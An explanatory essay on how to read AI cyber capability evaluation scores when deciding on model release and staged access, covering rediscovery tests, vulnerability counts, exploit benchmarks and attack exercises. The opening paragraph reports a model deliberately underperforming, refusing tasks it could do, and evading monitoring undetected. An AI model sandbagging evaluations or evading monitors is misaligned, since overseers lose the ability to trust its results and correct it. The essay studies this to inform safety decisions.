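Developers may release a model because it scored low on a capability evaluation, so it matters whether the score reflects a lack of ability. A model may refuse a task it could do. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes. A model may also do badly on purpose, and Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. Better tools or longer runs might also raise scores, so OpenAI treats all its results as a lower limit on what a model can do.

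The four kinds of gate below differ in how much a low score would show even if the model did its best.

**Blind rediscovery tests**, such as Anthropic's with 21 logic bugs, are easy to repeat and can measure recall for each class of vulnerability. Memorised answers can raise a score but not lower it, so in this respect a low score is more trustworthy than a high one. A low score would justify concluding that the model rarely finds such flaws by itself with that harness and number of runs.

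A model's poor result on an evaluation would not justify assuming that attackers using it would do equally badly, because an attacker may know which rule to ask about or may pay for many more runs.

A count of previously unknown flaws can't include memorised answers, but it depends heavily on which software the model searches. Mythos Preview found one confirmed vulnerability in curl and 271 security bugs in Firefox. Evaluators can therefore conclude almost nothing about a model from a low count alone.

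The count would be more informative if an older model searched the same code with the same budget, a comparison that Epoch AI did not have. If the new model found no more flaws of a given class than a model already on the market, the company could reasonably conclude that releasing it would add little to attackers' ability to find such flaws in similar software. A large company could easily afford to run both models at the price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, but people would still have to check the reports.

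A low score on an exploit development test would be fairly good evidence that the model can't give an unskilled attacker a working exploit for a hard target within the test's limits. The model may still succeed with more time. ExploitGym's standard set-up allowed two hours per task, but Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser in OpenAI's own tests.

A model's results also depend on its tools. The only other model to achieve full code execution on the ExploitBench scoreboard did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, and only with a proprietary harness. An attacker with a good harness might do better than the standard test predicts.

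Some tasks may also be impossible, so a raw score can understate a model's ability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra, a model at the Critical level, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws permit the required attack in the default setting. If the same holds for the slightly different version that OpenAI used, Astra solved about 61–71% of the solvable tasks.

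Full attack exercises come closest to measuring harm, but they are long and expensive, so testers can run only a few attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an exercise that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so a test with only one attempt would probably have missed this ability. The AI Security Institute also found that the model was still improving with more computation at the limit of 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

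A model can also fail an exercise for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, an exercise about industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. Epoch AI reports that a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A company therefore can't assume that an early version's result applies to the version it releases.

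A low score over many attempts would be reason to doubt that the model can carry out such an attack alone, but a skilled attacker might still find it useful by taking over at the step where it gets stuck. The institute's exercises have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score doesn't show that a model can break into well-defended networks. Mythos Preview's success shows only that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

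### When two gates disagree

The two sets of expert tests on Astra seem to conflict. In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On that evidence alone, OpenAI might have concluded that Astra fell short of the Critical level.

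OpenAI's experts gave Astra common research tools, up to 64 helper agents, and the source code of a browser and an operating system's kernel. The experts supervised the work but could not suggest ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both targets and wrote working exploits for them. The first browser exploit worked only on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted it to the official release after another 12 hours.

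The evaluations used different targets, and probably different amounts of time and computation, so both results can be correct. OpenAI acted on the more worrying result. That makes sense for a capability threshold, because one genuine success is enough to demonstrate the capability, even if the model fails in another set-up.

### Different scores for different decisions

Besides releasing or withholding a model, companies can now limit who uses its cyber abilities. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its models' cyber abilities, for which security professionals can apply. OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google also gave selected defenders access first. They received the model through the Fairwind Program,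 which Google describes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* as open to a trusted group of customers, government agencies and security partners.

A company can use different scores for different parts of the release decision. Scores on exploit development and full attacks are a better guide than discovery scores to whether the public should have a model's full cyber abilities, because they measure more of what an attacker has to do. For flaws that need almost no exploitation, however, discovery scores should count just as much.

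Class scores are most useful for deciding who should get early access and what the safeguards should block. In the invented example, eight successes on ten logic tasks would justify testing the model on many more logic flaws before release, but would not be enough to justify withholding it. If the larger test confirmed the improvement, the company could offer early access to organisations that run web applications as well as to the makers of browsers and operating systems.
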